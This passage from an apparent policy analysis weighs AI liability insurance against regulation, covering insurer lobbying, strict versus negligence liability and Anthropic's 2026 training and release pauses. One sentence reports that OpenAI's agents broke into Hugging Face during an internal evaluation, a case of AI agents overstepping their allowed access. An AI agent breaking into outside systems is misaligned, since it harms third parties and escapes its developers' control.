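Insurers may all refuse to sell $20 billion of cover. The requirement would then amount to a ban, which insurers could lift by agreeing to cover the model. Some people would welcome this as a cautious default. CSIS acknowledges that it is uncomfortable to leave public safety to private companies that don't answer to voters and need only consider their own losses. It replies that legislation has often come too late, as in cybersecurity, where insurers' requirements shaped what companies did while Congress passed only narrow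 laws.

### Insurers' politics and the place of regulation

Insurers have often supported stricter safety rules. American underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and CSIS credits it with many of the model fire codes that governments later adopted. Car insurers lobbied for airbags. These rules made buildings and cars safer without reducing demand for insurance, whereas an insurer collects no premiums on a withheld capability. An insurer that charged 25% above expected claims would earn $50 million a year before expenses from covering the capability in the main example, and nothing if the government banned it. So insurers would probably lobby more eagerly for safeguards than for bans.

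When insurers stop an activity, the government may restart it. Trout recalls that when insurers withdrew from terrorism cover after the attacks of September 11, 2001, major construction projects and commercial aviation stopped, and the government intervened. If insurers refused to cover a profitable AI capability, developers could ask for the same help, and might withhold the capability only until they got it.

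Another worry is that politicians will cite liability and insurance as a reason not to regulate. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) says a growing number of people on the libertarian right are making this argument. For example, David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, responded to Anthropic's call for a slowdown by telling the company to stop pretending it needed "a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability" (*AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, Talking Points Memo, 2026).

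Weil also wants liability to be the main tool of AI governance, but for a different reason. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects the view that liability should merely fill gaps until regulation arrives, because it directly addresses the central problem that AI companies impose risks on others. Weil (2024) still leaves room for regulation, saying in *The limits of liability* that liability alone can't solve public good problems, where everyone benefits from something that no single company has enough reason to pay for.

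Insurance would be a poor replacement for regulation of the capabilities in this section. A regulator can block a release because of a small chance of extinction, a risk that an insurer can't charge for. If the block applies to every developer, none has to fear losing customers to domestic rivals. Regulators can also be wrong, slow or open to lobbying. But insurance works best when regulators already require the tests and incident reports that underwriters need, so there is little reason to treat the two as alternatives.

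### The pauses and restrictions of 2026

Anthropic announced on November 30, 2026 that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay reports that Amodei wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that he said no specific incident had prompted the decision. Amodei did not give insurance as a reason. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

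Insurance could still have mattered indirectly. A month earlier, Anthropic had warned investors in its prospectus that its insurance might not be enough for a catastrophe, so its managers knew that the company would bear most of such a loss. This fits the pessimist's view that developers are more careful when they are uninsured, but Amodei's stated beliefs, pressure from employees or the lawsuit that California had filed against OpenAI two weeks before could explain the decision equally well.

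The pause is also relevant to the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. Anthropic acted alone, and Amodei says that it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. But this restraint may have required only a small sacrifice. Because other research continues, Lifland's median estimate is that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland expects that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A company might accept delays this short and still release a capability worth billions.

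After Amodei's first essay in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they agreed with it and appeared willing to join a slowdown, according to Talking Points Memo. This fits the example of the two developers, where each gives up much less if its rival also slows down. According to CSIS, the Trump administration also restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models through export controls, which don't depend on what a developer expects to pay its victims.

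Keeping a model from the public doesn't remove all of its risk. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. An insurer that based premiums only on released products would overlook the risk of such accidents, and a developer could get a discount for withholding a model that its own staff kept using. Lifland quotes Amodei's proposal that the government should be able to block internal training and use as well as commercial releases.

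Amodei also wrote in his November essay that regulation should not replace or weaken existing liability, and that complying with regulation should not protect a company from lawsuits. He thinks AI companies should pay for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault, but he rejects the view that liability is enough by itself. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports his position on liability. *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026), an industry article, suggests that this position may matter more to insurers than the delay.

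A negligence rule would preserve the current incentive to take care, but it would give insurers much less reason to discourage dangerous releases than Weil's strict liability would. A careful developer that released the capability in the main example would owe nothing for the $200 million of expected harm, so its insurer would have no reason to charge for the release unless a court would consider the release itself careless. Dividing responsibility by fault would also make criminals who can't pay liable for much of the harm from misuse.

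Anthropic would rely on the government to stop such releases. In October it told California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that officials should be able to ask a court to block the release of a risky model (Rozen, 2026, *Anthropic Tells California Governor Courts Should Be Able to Block Risky AI Models*). A court order could stop a release even if the developer had taken reasonable care and could afford to pay for an accident.
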